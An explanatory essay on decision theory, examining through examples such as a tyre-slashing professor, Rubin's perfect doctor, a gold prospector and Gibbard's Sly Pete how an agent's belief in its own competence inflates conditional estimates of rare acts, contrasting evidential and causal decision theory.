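# How belief in one's own competence distorts the judgement of one's choices

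## A competent agent imagines a foolish act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose among its options. On most versions of the theory, the agent supposes that it takes each option in turn, estimates how good the result would be, and picks the option with the best estimate. The agent may also believe, perhaps reasonably, that it usually chooses the best option. But if it relies on this belief while making the estimates, it can mistakenly argue that an act must be worth doing because a good chooser like itself would not otherwise do it.

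A professor who knows he is clever imagines walking out to the car park and slashing the tyres of his own car. He thinks he would never do that without a good reason, so if he did it, he must have had one. Perhaps he desperately wanted to avoid going somewhere that evening, and the flat tyres gave him an excuse that nobody could question. The slashing makes sense in the scene he has imagined, but he has no such reason today. He dreads no appointment, the car runs, and if he slashed the tyres now, he would have to pay for new ones and walk a long way home.

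Both thoughts are sound. If the professor learned tomorrow that he had slashed his tyres, he might well be right to guess that he had a good reason. Slashing them now would still be a plain loss. He goes wrong only if he treats that guess as a reason to slash them.

### The inference in five steps

Write X for any act the professor might consider. His reasoning then goes like this:

1. I usually choose well.
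2. So if I choose X, X is probably the best thing I could do.
3. So X has a high value on the supposition that I choose it.
4. Options should be ranked by their value on that supposition.
5. So X ranks high, whatever X is.

Because the argument says "whatever X is", it doesn't depend on tyres. Every step works equally well if X is "resign my chair" or "eat the chalk", so a professor relying only on this argument could not tell a good idea from a terrible one. Some step must be false or not follow from the one before it. We need a few terms to identify which.

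An *option* is something the agent can settle by deciding. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, treats options as propositions, no two of which can be true together, such as "the professor slashes his tyres" and "the professor leaves his tyres alone". Schwarz (2020) adds that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure of, so "slash the tyres for some excellent reason" is not an option for a professor who knows of no such reason. He can decide to slash the tyres, but he can't decide that there is a dreadful dinner to escape from. Much of the five steps' persuasiveness comes from blurring this distinction, so that he starts by evaluating the slashing and finishes by evaluating the slashing plus an excuse.

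The *conditional probability* of S given A, written P(S | A), is the probability of S if one takes A as known. It equals P(S and A) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The probability of heads on the first toss is 3/4, and the probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is 5/8. The probability of heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is therefore 5/8 divided by 3/4, which is 5/6. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but getting heads is evidence that the coin has two heads, so it raises the probability of heads on the second toss from 3/4 to 5/6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also uses a coin, one of unknown bias, to show that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it.

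The *expected value* of an option (usually called "expected utility" in the literature) is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of passing, which she values at 1, and a 10% chance of failing after all that work, which she values at −8. The expected value of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. If she has fun instead, she has a 20% chance of passing anyway, which she values at 5, and an 80% chance of failing, which she values at −2, for an expected value of −0.6. So she should study. Her case is easy because studying really does raise her chance of passing, and it makes no difference whether one treats studying as evidence of a pass or as a cause of one.

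For the professor it makes all the difference, because there are two ways to suppose that something happens. The textbook's example is the hypothesis that Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons succeeded in 1944. One can add this to everything one already believes and revise the rest as little as possible. Hitler used no such weapons, so something must have stopped him, perhaps an act of sabotage. That is *evidential supposition*: one supposes a thing as if one had learned that it was so. Or one can keep the world as it was up to 1944, let the weapons work, and ask what would have come of it. Then Hitler would probably have used them and might have won the war. That is *counterfactual supposition*, which holds fixed whatever the supposed event would not affect. (The textbook calls it subjunctive supposition.)

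The professor can suppose in two ways that he slashes his tyres. If he supposes it evidentially, he still assumes that he is acting sensibly, so he concludes that he must have overlooked an appointment he dreads. If he supposes it counterfactually, he keeps the day as it is, with no such appointment, and imagines that he briefly lacks good sense.

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* discusses a similar case from a 1977 article by Frank Jackson. Two people stand on a high building with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, he would die. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net and he would live. On Gallow's reading, neither says anything false, because the first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net while the second holds fixed his own wish to live. Whatever the right account of such conditionals,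 someone deciding whether to jump should rely on the first speaker's claim.

The two main schools of decision theory disagree about which kind of supposition an agent should use when ranking its options. Kment expresses what they share as U(A) = Σ P_A(O) × V(O), where V(O) is the value of outcome O, P_A(O) is the probability of O on the supposition that one does A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the professor ranks slashing by the value he would expect if he learned that he was going to slash, taking into account any good reasons he would then infer. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), he ranks it by what he would expect it to cause in his actual circumstances, which is a set of ruined tyres.

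### Where one can get off

A reader can object to steps 1 and 2 on the ground that a person shouldn't use them while still deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 2000 that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, the professor has no degree of belief about what he will do while he is making up his mind. Step 2 would then be impossible, because calculating a conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal decision theorist James Joyce replied in 2002 that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including his own acts. Everyday life seems to support Joyce, since a man reading a menu can be fairly sure that he will end up with the soup while he is still choosing.

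A simpler objection is that step 2 does not follow from step 1. "I usually choose well" is a claim about choices on average, and slashing one's tyres is an unusual choice. Suppose the professor gets 990 out of every 1,000 choices right, and one in 1,000 is an act as odd as the slashing. Every one of those odd acts could be a mistake and he could still have the same record, since they would make up only a tenth of his mistakes. His record is therefore very weak evidence about this choice, even though it is good evidence about the kinds of choices he usually makes.

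The professor could also draw the opposite conclusion, that if he slashed his tyres, he must have lost his mind. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent in roughly that position. It is almost certain to take a second-rate action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, it should conclude that the rays have damaged it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. Evidential reasoning might therefore lead it to rank the second-rate action above the best one. So an agent that drops step 2 and reads an out-of-character act as a malfunction is still not safe, because its estimate of the act is now too low instead of too high. Soares and Fallenstein trace both errors to the same fault, which is that the agent has counted correlations about what could in fact cause it to act that way, and these are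 irrelevant to what the act would do.

The move from step 2 to step 3 also has a gap, because the "best" choice is only better than the alternatives in the same situation. If the professor would slash his tyres only to get out of a dreadful evening, then choosing to slash them is a sign that the evening is dreadful. The expected value of slashing, given that he chooses it, could easily be lower than that of an ordinary day with the tyres intact. Under EDT he would then leave the tyres alone, which is the right answer, though he would reach it by considering an evening that was never going to happen. For the inference to lead him to slash them, the reason he imagines has to be a gain and not just an escape, such as a stranger's offer of a fortune for four slashed tyres.

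Defenders of EDT usually aim at step 3 as well, but they appeal to what the agent knows about himself. The professor does not need to infer his reasons from his choice, because he can examine them directly. He has found nothing in his diary and nobody has offered him money. Given that knowledge, the news that he was about to slash would be no further sign of a good reason. His knowledge of his reasons *screens off* his choice from the facts he was hoping to infer, meaning that once he has that knowledge, the choice is no additional evidence about them. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because it assumes that whatever moves the agent to act also produces a feeling, a "tickle", that he can notice before he acts. Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s to show that following EDT leads to the same choices as following CDT, without needing the notion of cause.

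The argument that looking inward before choosing makes the choice uninformative works rather well for the professor, but less well for people who can't say why they choose as they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose by them, and that a theory of rational choice should cover those agents too. Paul Horwich added that even an agent who knows that her choice springs from her beliefs and desires may not know by what mechanism. A skilled chooser who works by hunches fits that description. Her choice can reflect something she has noticed about the situation but can't put into words, and then looking inward beforehand won't make the choice uninformative, however much of it she does.

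A causal decision theorist can accept the professor's argument up to step 3 and object only to step 4. She can agree that he usually chooses well, and that learning he had slashed his tyres would be evidence that he had a good reason. But that doesn't bear on whether he should slash them, because slashing them will not put an appointment in his diary or a rich stranger in the car park. On this view, a decision should aim to produce a good outcome, and evidence of a good outcome is no reason to act unless the act helps bring that outcome about.

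Step 4 is still defensible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists arguments for the evidential approach. Probabilistic independence has a clean definition, while causal independence does not. Anyone who rejects EDT also has to hold that rational agents sometimes pick an act they find less desirable than an available alternative, which sounds odd. The choice of decision theory therefore determines where the professor's argument has to stop. Someone who rejects step 4 can stop it there, whatever the merits of the earlier steps, but someone who accepts step 4 has to find a fault in an earlier step for every agent, including the one with the hunches.

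### What kind of mistake it is

The professor's reasoning resembles rationalisation in that he supplies reasons to fit an act, but he does so before acting. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) defines rationalisation as acting first and only later making up beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. The professor has not touched his tyres, so he has nothing to excuse or be embarrassed about. Nor does he need a motive to go wrong, since a machine with no self-image would reach the same conclusion from the same premises.

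Researchers who study formal agents call a related error a spurious counterfactual. *Spurious Counterfactuals*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, applies the term to spuriously low evaluations of a possible action that the agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling. For example, an agent that knows it will go left can prove that going right would lose it ten points, since in classical logic a false statement implies anything, and so it goes left. The professor's evaluation is spuriously high instead, but in both cases the evaluation comes from the agent's reasoning about itself and not from the effects of the act. One proposed repair is therefore to have the agent evaluate a version of itself with the choice written in.

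The professor need not be overconfident either. He could check step 1 against his track record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes William Alston's example of such an argument, in which one collects a sample of perceptual beliefs and uses the proportion that are true to estimate how reliable perception is. The professor can do the same with 200 of his past decisions. If 190 turned out to be the best he could have done, he is entitled to about 95% confidence in his choices of that sort. Some philosophers would say he could hardly reason at all without this kind of trust; Lehrer (1997) treats self-trust as the basis of reason and knowledge.

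Being less confident would not fix the professor's reasoning either. If he cut his confidence from 95% to 70%, he would still treat his choosing an option as evidence that the option is good, though weaker evidence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, similarly warns that adding uncertainty to an agent's reasoning does not guarantee that its counterfactuals will be reasonable. The problem gets worse the better the professor really is at choosing, because his choosing X would then be stronger evidence that X is good, and his estimate of X can be further from what X would actually do.

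## How belief in one's own competence acts as a confounder

Statisticians see the same problem in hospital records. Good doctors give each treatment to the patients most likely to benefit from it, so those patients do well partly because of the treatment and partly because a doctor picked them for it. The records alone don't separate these two influences. The better doctors are at picking patients, the more the recorded outcomes can differ from the treatment's own effect.

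A *confounder* is a factor that influences both a choice and its outcome, making them correlate beyond any effect one has on the other. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, uses the example of cigarette lighters. People who carry lighters may have more strokes, but only because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes strokes. Taking away the lighters would not prevent any strokes if people kept smoking. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns that definitions of the term vary, though its own account also starts from a common cause.

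*Confounding by indication* occurs when an illness influences both which treatment patients get and how they fare afterwards. UC Davis' *Confounding*, a set of course notes, describes a drug that has no effect but looks harmful because sicker patients are more likely to take it. According to *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for research on medicines, this confounding is hard to measure because doctors choose treatments based on the outcome they individually expect for each patient. A researcher can adjust for a patient's recorded age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that the patient looked grey.

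### The perfect doctor

The statistician Donald Rubin's "perfect doctor" is an extreme case. The textbook chapter *Causality* gives a version with four patients, who can each have either a drug or surgery. The doctor knows, "through expertise or magic", how many years each patient would live with either treatment, and she gives each of them the better one.

| Patient | Years with drug | Years with surgery | Doctor's choice | Years lived |
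|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | surgery | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | drug | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | surgery | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | drug | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | | 6.5 |

Average survival would be 6 years if everyone had surgery and 4 if everyone took the drug, so surgery is better by 2 years. But the hospital's records contain only the last two columns, where the surgery patients lived 6 years on average and the drug patients lived 7. A casual reader would conclude that the drug is better by a year. If the hospital then gave everyone the drug, average survival would drop from 6.5 years to 4.

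In this example, only the estimate for the drug is wrong. The surgery patients lived 6 years on average, the same average that all four would have reached with surgery. The drug patients lived 3 years longer on average than all four would have with the drug, because the doctor gave it only to the two people who would have lived a long time with either treatment. The doctor should keep choosing as she does, since her choices yield an average of 6.5 years and giving everyone the same treatment yields at most 6. But a fifth patient about whom nothing is known should have the surgery.

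### Setting the act from outside

The hospital could find out what the treatments do by taking the choice away from the doctor, for example by tossing a coin. An *intervention*, written do(a), sets the act to a from outside and so cuts its links to whatever normally causes it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates a treatment that makes patients worse off by about 0.5 on average. A perfect doctor gives it only to patients it won't harm, and so the treated patients do better than the untreated ones. When a "clueless" doctor decides by flipping a fair coin, the difference between the groups is close to the true −0.5.

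One can also carry out an intervention on paper. *Decision theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a small model in which the season affects whether it is sunny, and sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. Someone who learns only that a certain day was sunny should think it more likely that the day fell in summer. Someone who sets the weather to "sunny" by intervention ignores the season's usual effect on the weather and recalculates how many people go to the beach, leaving the rest of the model and their estimate of the season unchanged.

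Pearl (2021) argues in *Causation and Decision Theory* that calculating expected value requires the probabilities that hold under an intervention. Ordinary conditional probabilities lead to silly advice, such as telling patients to avoid the doctor because a visit is a sign of serious illness.

The difference between the two estimates has a simple form. Write s for a possible state of the world, such as where some gold lies, and U(a, s) for the value of doing a in that state. Suppose also that the act doesn't influence the state. Then the expected value of a, conditional on choosing it, is

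E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s),

and its expected value under an intervention is

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(s) × U(a, s).

The values U(a, s) are the same in both lines, so subtracting leaves

E[U | a] − E[U | do(a)] = Σ [P(s | a) − P(s)] × U(a, s).

The term in square brackets is how much choosing a shifts the agent's belief in s. The gap between the estimates therefore consists entirely of these shifts, each weighted by how much that state matters to someone doing a.

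By Bayes' rule, P(s | a) equals P(s) multiplied by P(a | s) / P(a), so this ratio determines the size of the shift. If the agent is equally likely to choose a in every state, the ratio is 1 and there is no shift. If he hardly ever chooses a, the ratio can be huge. An act he performs one day in a thousand could multiply the probability of some state by up to a thousand, whereas an act he performs nine days in ten can raise a probability by at most about a ninth. Estimates of acts he rarely performs, such as slashing his own tyres, are therefore at greatest risk.

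### The prospector

A prospector has time to dig at one of two sites today. Gold lies at exactly one of them. With probability 0.9 it is at site a and worth 10, and with probability 0.1 it is at site b and worth 20. Digging at the wrong site yields nothing. The prospector believes that he picks the right site 95% of the time, whichever site that is. Today, however, as he compares his options, he has no evidence about where the gold is beyond the 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities.

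Where he digs doesn't affect where the gold is. Under an intervention, digging at a is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and digging at b is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, so he should dig at a.

To get the conditional values, imagine 1,000 days that fit his beliefs about himself.

| | Gold at a | Gold at b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He digs at a | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| He digs at b | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

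He digs at site a on 860 days and finds gold on 855 of them, a success rate of 99.4%, so a is worth 9.94 conditional on his choosing it. He digs at site b on 140 days and finds gold on 95 of them, or 67.9%. Since the gold there is worth 20, b is worth 13.57 conditional on his choosing it. This reverses the ranking of the sites, since on average a is worth 9 and b is worth 2. If he relies on the conditional figures, he will choose b over a and expect nearly seven times what b is worth on average.

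The formula for the gap accounts for the whole difference. Supposing that he chooses b raises his belief in gold there from 10% to 67.9%. With a prize of 20, this adds 11.57 to the value of b, taking it from 2 to 13.57. Supposing that he chooses a raises his belief in gold there only from 90% to 99.4%, which adds 0.94. Both sites look better than they are, but the unlikely site gains so much more that the ranking reverses.

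On most of the 140 days when he goes to b, he has smelled something there, but today he hasn't. A defender of EDT may say that a prospector who notices no inclination towards b should already have stopped applying the 95% to today. Strictly speaking, the confounder is the location of the gold, which influences his choice through his sense of smell and also determines what he finds. His belief in his own competence is the belief that the location influences his choice in this way. This belief distorts his estimates just as much if he is wrong about his sense of smell, because the conditional values come from what he believes about himself.

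The next table gives the conditional values for other levels of reliability. The values under an intervention remain 9 and 2 in every row.

| How often he thinks he picks the right site | Value of a, given that he chooses it | Value of b, given that he chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.00 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 9.55 | 4.12 |
| 80% | 9.73 | 6.15 |
| 90% | 9.88 | 10.00 |
| 95% | 9.94 | 13.57 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 20.00 |

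At 50% confidence, the prospector is like the clueless doctor with the coin. His choices are unrelated to where the gold is, so the gap disappears. As his confidence grows, his estimate for b rises slowly and then very fast, overtaking his estimate for a at just under 90%. A prospector who is 80% sure of his judgement makes the same mistake as one who is 95% sure, but it doesn't lead him to the wrong choice, because his inflated estimate for b is still below his estimate for a. At 100%, the odds no longer affect his estimates. He compares only the prizes, 10 at a and 20 at b, so he would go to b even if gold turned up there only one day in a million.

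The argument works only if the prospector's confidence in picking the right site holds whichever site has the gold. A man who always digs at a is right 90% of the time without any skill at finding gold, because the gold is there 90% of the time. The argument depends instead on how much more often the prospector goes to b when the gold is there than when it isn't. He believes he goes to b 95% of the time when the gold is there and 5% of the time when it isn't.

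### Does choosing count as intervening?

If the prospector's decision to dig at b counts as do(b), he should value it at 2. But no one is intervening from outside to make him dig there. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theorists is about whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, describes one moral of their work as the claim that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions. The drawback, as *Decision theory* explains, is that an agent that ranks its acts this way must treat its own act, given everything it already knows, as uncorrelated with anything except the act's effects. The prospector thinks this assumption is false on most of his working days.

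Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that choices are interventions in the technical sense. A robot's program and inputs may fully determine what it does, so that no outside factor could set its act independently, yet the robot still has decisions to make. In another case, the only outside factor might be random electrical noise in an agent's muscles. The noise would qualify as an intervention, but the agent can't control it, so it would be odd to evaluate an option by supposing that the noise caused it.

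Schwarz also discusses a problem that he credits to a 2017 paper by Stern, which is that an agent can be influenced by spurious evidence even when she conditions on an intervention. Suppose she considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, the intervention and a certain outcome each have a 90% chance, and on the second, they each have a 10% chance. The two events are independent on both hypotheses, so she is certain that the intervention does nothing to bring about the outcome. Her probability for the outcome starts at 50%. If she learns that the intervention has happened, she becomes 90% confident of the first hypothesis, and her probability for the outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. She would be wrong to treat that rise as a reason to intervene.

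One can fix this by calculating an option's value separately under each hypothesis about the facts and what would cause what, then averaging the results, weighted by one's present confidence in each hypothesis. The choice itself must not change that confidence. For the prospector, the hypotheses are "the gold is at a" and "the gold is at b", with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the averages are again 9 and 2. Schwarz concludes that decision theory can do without interventions, while Pearl holds that causal models with interventions have settled what the right probabilities are. The dispute matters for robots and for agents unsure of the chances, but on either view, deciding to dig leaves the prospector's odds at 9 to 1.

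### Two kinds of competence

"I usually choose well" can mean two things, and only the first produces the prospector's figures. *Tracking competence* is choosing what is in fact best because one's choices respond to the facts. The perfect doctor has it, and so does a prospector with a real nose for gold. *Expected-value competence* is choosing what is best given one's evidence. The man who always digs at *a* has this kind, and has it perfectly if the 9 to 1 odds are all he ever knows. He would dig there wherever the gold was, so his choice is no evidence of its location.

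A good track record doesn't show why someone's decisions were good. A professor who made 190 good decisions out of 200 may have a gift for sensing the facts, or he may have faced mostly easy decisions and followed the obvious evidence. To tell which, one has to compare his results with those of someone who chose each option as often as he did, but at random.

Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, make this comparison for medicine. They take the average outcome under doctors' usual decisions and subtract the average outcome if the same share of patients were treated without any useful information about who would benefit. The difference, which they call G, equals the covariance between being treated and benefiting from treatment. If G is above zero, the doctors are using something informative, whether or not they know it. The same calculation applies to the prospector. On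 days when his nose works, he earns 10.45 on average. Choosing at random, with an 86% chance of digging at a and a 14% chance of digging at b, would earn him 8.02 on average, so his G is 2.43.

A chooser whose choices track the facts may not be worth following. Shahn and Stensrud point out that G can be above zero even if no doctor does better than giving everyone the treatment that won in a clinical trial. In one of their examples, treating everyone improves the average outcome by 0.25 over treating no one, on a scale from 0 to 1, while doctors' usual decisions improve it by only 0.05. If no doctor does worse than treating no one, then at most 20% of consultations are with a doctor whose judgement is at least as good as treating everyone. A prospector whose nose is right 80% of the time is in a similar position. His G is 1.62, so he does smell gold, but following his nose earns 8.80, while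 always digging at a earns 9. His nose would have to be right more than about 82% of the time for following it to earn more.

When someone has expected-value competence, their choice is evidence about what evidence they had. Suppose the prospector has no nose for gold but buys a survey report each morning. The report names the right site 95% of the time, whichever site that is, and he sensibly digs at the site it names. His daughter hasn't read today's report. If she sees him set off for b, she can infer that the report named b, and she should put the chance of gold there at 67.9%. Her father reached the same figure when he read the report, before choosing where to dig. For him the report screens off the choice, so the gap between the two estimates is zero.

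On a morning when no report comes, his daughter might still see him heading for b and think that he must know something. He can't reason that way about himself, because he knows the letterbox was empty. If he supposes that he digs at b anyway, his competence gives him no reason to expect gold there, and he could conclude at most that he would be making a mistake. The same is true of the professor if by "I usually choose well" he only means that he makes good use of what he knows. He can learn something new from step 2 of his argument only if he believes that his choices respond to facts he can't find by going through his own evidence.

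## Two readings of "if I did that"

The prospector's daughter can truthfully say, "If my father digs at b today, there is probably gold there," but her father would be foolish to take this as advice. Allan Gibbard gave a poker example with the same structure in *Two Recent Theories of Conditionals* (1980), and philosophers still argue about it.

A *conditional* is a sentence of the form "if A, then C". "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an *indicative* conditional, and nearly everyone accepts it, because somebody certainly killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a *subjunctive* conditional, and hardly anyone accepts it except people who believe a second gunman was ready to shoot. We judge the indicative by taking it as given that Kennedy was killed and supposing that Oswald didn't do it. For the subjunctive, we imagine the moment just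 before the shot without Oswald there and ask whether Kennedy would have survived.

### Sly Pete

Sly Pete and Mr Stone are playing poker on a Mississippi riverboat. Pete must either call, in which case the better hand wins, or fold and give up the pot. Gibbard has two henchmen there. Zack sees Stone's hand, which is quite good, and signals it to Pete. Jack sees both hands and knows that Pete's is worse. Then everyone but the players has to leave the room. Gibbard later receives two unsigned notes, one reading "If Pete called, he won" and the other "If Pete called, he lost." He trusts both men, so he concludes that Pete folded.

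Neither henchman has made a mistake. Zack doesn't know what Pete is holding. He knows only that Pete knows Stone's hand and wouldn't call with a worse one, so if Pete called, he must have had the better hand. Zack's note depends entirely on Pete's competence and the signal Pete received. If Zack had thought Pete too drunk to read the signal, he would have had no grounds for writing the note. Jack's note depends on the cards and would be just as well supported if Pete were incompetent.

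*Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (Krzyżanowska, 2018) retells the story with both sentences in the future tense, and Pete overhears them before he decides. "If Pete calls, he will lose" is excellent advice for him. "If Pete calls, he will win" would be terrible advice, although Zack can reasonably say it to someone else. If Pete is thinking quickly, he will see why Zack believes it and ignore it. But if he is flustered, he might decide that Zack is reliable, that he must have misread the signal himself, and that he should call. He would then be letting Zack's confidence in his judgement override the information that made his judgement good.

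Krzyżanowska argues that Zack's sentence would be bad advice even if Jack were about as uncertain as Zack. In this version of the case, Jack has seen only Stone's four of a kind, and works out that Pete has less than a 5% chance of a better hand. Pete can still learn from Jack's sentence what calling would probably lead to, which he can't learn from Zack's.

### The Ramsey test

Zack and Jack reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. The usual explanation goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that when two people argue about "If p, will q?", they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. In this procedure, which philosophers call the *Ramsey test*, a person adds the if-clause to everything they believe, changes as little else as possible to make room for it, and sees whether they now accept the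 main clause. Zack knows that Pete is cunning but doesn't know his cards, so when he adds "Pete calls", he has to suppose that the cards are good. Jack knows the cards, so he has to suppose that Pete's cunning has failed him.

In terms of probability, the test requires one's confidence in "if A, C" to equal P(C | A). *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory* (Cantwell, 2012) shows that, under this rule, ranking options as EDT does is the same as weighting each outcome by one's confidence in the indicative "if I do A, I will get this outcome". Any objection to using indicatives as guides to action is therefore also an objection to EDT.

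The test doesn't mislead Pete. He knows both hands, so when he adds "I call" to his beliefs, he concludes that he loses the pot and is left wondering why he called. He goes wrong only if he adopts a conclusion that Zack reached only because he didn't know Pete's cards. The prospector is worse off, because his nose responds to something that isn't among his beliefs. When he adds "I dig at b", nothing he knows stops him from inferring that the gold is there.

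Gibbard concluded from the riverboat case that indicatives are neither true nor false. Schwarz, in *Gibbard and Jackson on the probability of conditionals*, adds a puzzle that he credits to Frank Jackson. Someone tosses two fair coins, and the conditional is "if the first coin landed heads, the coins match". Learning that the coins match seems to make the conditional almost certain, while learning that the second coin landed tails seems to make it almost certainly false. But both pieces of news are true whenever both coins land tails, which happens a quarter of the time.

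These two judgements can't both be more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose the conditional is more than 80% likely to be true when the coins match, and more than 80% likely to be false when the second coin lands tails. The coins match half the time, so tosses on which they match and the conditional is false make up less than 10% of all tosses. Likewise, tosses on which the second coin lands tails and the conditional is true make up less than 10%. Every toss with two tails belongs to one of these groups, which together make up less than 20% of tosses, but two tails come up 25% of the time. Schwarz concludes that we can't trust our intuitions about which evidence supports a conditional. Anyone who feels that his good record supports "if I do this, it will turn out well" therefore has reason to doubt that feeling.

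### Three ways to imagine missing a plane

Anyone who imagines acting out of character must also imagine how the act could come about. Ruth, who is never late, has a ten o'clock flight. The gate closes at 9:40, and the drive to the airport takes an hour. At eight, when she is ready to leave, she considers reading the newspaper until nine.

She can revise the facts. She would never sit there unless the airline had delayed the flight, so she supposes that it has. In that case she enjoys her newspaper and catches the plane. Zack revised the facts in the same way to fit Pete's call, and so did the professor when he imagined slashing his tyres.

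She can revise her view of herself. Since the flight is on time, she infers that if she sat reading the paper while it boarded, something would have to be wrong with her. Someone who would do that may well have lost her passport too, and perhaps shouldn't be driving, so an hour with the newspaper looks even worse to her than a missed flight.

She can also keep both beliefs, that the flight leaves at ten and that she is sensible, and imagine that something outside her makes her sit with the newspaper until nine. The actual consequence of reading it is then that she reaches the airport at ten and has to pay for a later flight.

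Revising the facts and revising her view of herself are both forms of evidential supposition, and which is more plausible depends on how competent Ruth is. Suppose her husband sees on his phone at nine that she is still at home. The airline delays one flight in 50 and warns its passengers, and Ruth then stays at home nine times out of ten. If she otherwise loses track of time on one morning in 500, he should be about 90% sure that the flight is late. If she loses track of time on one morning in 20, he should be only about 27% sure. But at eight o'clock Ruth knows that the airline has sent no warning, so neither percentage matters to her.

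Letting the act come from outside also raises a difficulty, which Schwarz describes in *Why would you do that?*. Someone who is afraid of heights sensibly keeps away from a cliff edge. If we suppose that she goes there because she isn't afraid, she may enjoy herself, and we may wrongly conclude that she should have gone. If we suppose that she is still afraid but a glitch in her brain takes her there, she will probably turn round at once and seek medical advice. Similarly, if a glitch made Ruth sit down with the newspaper, it might be over by five past eight. She would then see the clock, run for the car and still catch her plane, so sitting down would seem to do almost no harm.

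A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests also holding fixed the agent's beliefs and desires, and supposing that whatever moves her to act keeps moving her until she has finished. Schwarz replies that this leaves us imagining a very strange person. Ruth, for example, might struggle to explain why she was still reading.

The answer hardly matters for Ruth, since the plane leaves at ten whatever she says. Kment would hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the departure time. The same rule holds fixed any weakness that would later spoil an agent's plans. Schwarz's post discusses Professor Procrastinate, who knows that if he agrees to write a review, he will never finish it. He should imagine himself agreeing and then not finishing it, even if he would only have agreed in a fit of diligence.

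If the laws of nature settle everything we do, an act from outside also seems to require either a broken law or a different distant past. Gallow argues that it requires neither, but *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* questions that argument.

### Which conditionals should guide a decision?

In 1978 Gibbard and William Harper, who developed an early version of CDT, assumed that people weighing a decision should use subjunctives, asking what would happen if they performed each act. For Pete, "If I were to call, I would win" is false, because calling wouldn't improve his cards. Zack shouldn't assert it about Pete either, since he doesn't know what Pete is holding. So if Zack has to give his advice in the subjunctive, he won't give Pete the bad advice.

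Keith DeRose objected in 2010 that people usually deliberate in the indicative and are right to do so. For example, "If we take a cab, we won't be late" helps people decide whether to take one. DeRose also noticed that the indicative and subjunctive versions of a conditional about the future don't differ in truth the way the two about Kennedy do. It sounds inconsistent to claim that Eve will sin if one puts her in a certain situation but wouldn't sin if one were to put her there.

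DeRose does exclude indicatives with *backtracking* grounds, where the speaker reasons from the act back to its causes and then forward to some other result. Dohrn, in *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*, quotes DeRose's example of Sophie, who is choosing between a seminary and the army. Choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that almost always kills people before they are 40. She can accept "If I go to seminary, I will die before the age of 40", but it gives her no reason to join the army, since she already either has the condition or doesn't. On DeRose's account, Zack reasons the same way, from the call back to good cards and then forward to a win, while Jack reasons straight from the call to the loss. DeRose thinks a speaker who adds "were", as in "If Pete were to call", marks the conditional as free of backtracking. In a reply to a critic,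 DeRose (2012) argued that this is a difference in literal content.

Krzyżanowska denies that backtracking is the problem. Someone who tells Malcolm that he should study law if he wants a well-paid job has reasoned backwards from the job to the degree, and the advice is fine. This is a weak counterexample, because the adviser is reasoning from a goal to a means and doesn't need to explain why Malcolm would study law. Krzyżanowska has a better example, in which Felicity thinks she sees Felix in an outrageous purple suede jacket and remarks that if he wears that, he will be able to wear just about anything. A shy Felix shouldn't take this as advice, since wearing the jacket would only be a sign of confidence. Krzyżanowska holds that the remark involves no reasoning about causes, though DeRose could reply that confidence is what causes someone to wear such a jacket.

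She herself thinks useless conditionals depend on an *inference to the best explanation*, in which the speaker works out what would best explain the act and then draws conclusions from that. Charlie's friend sees him at a Maserati dealership and concludes that if he buys one, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel. Wealth would be the best explanation of such a purchase, but the purchase wouldn't make Charlie wealthy. Charlie can, however, use the conditional that if he buys a Maserati, he will have to pay at least €100,000. The diagnosis fits both Zack, who explains the call by a winning hand, and the professor, who found a very good explanation for something he hadn't done.

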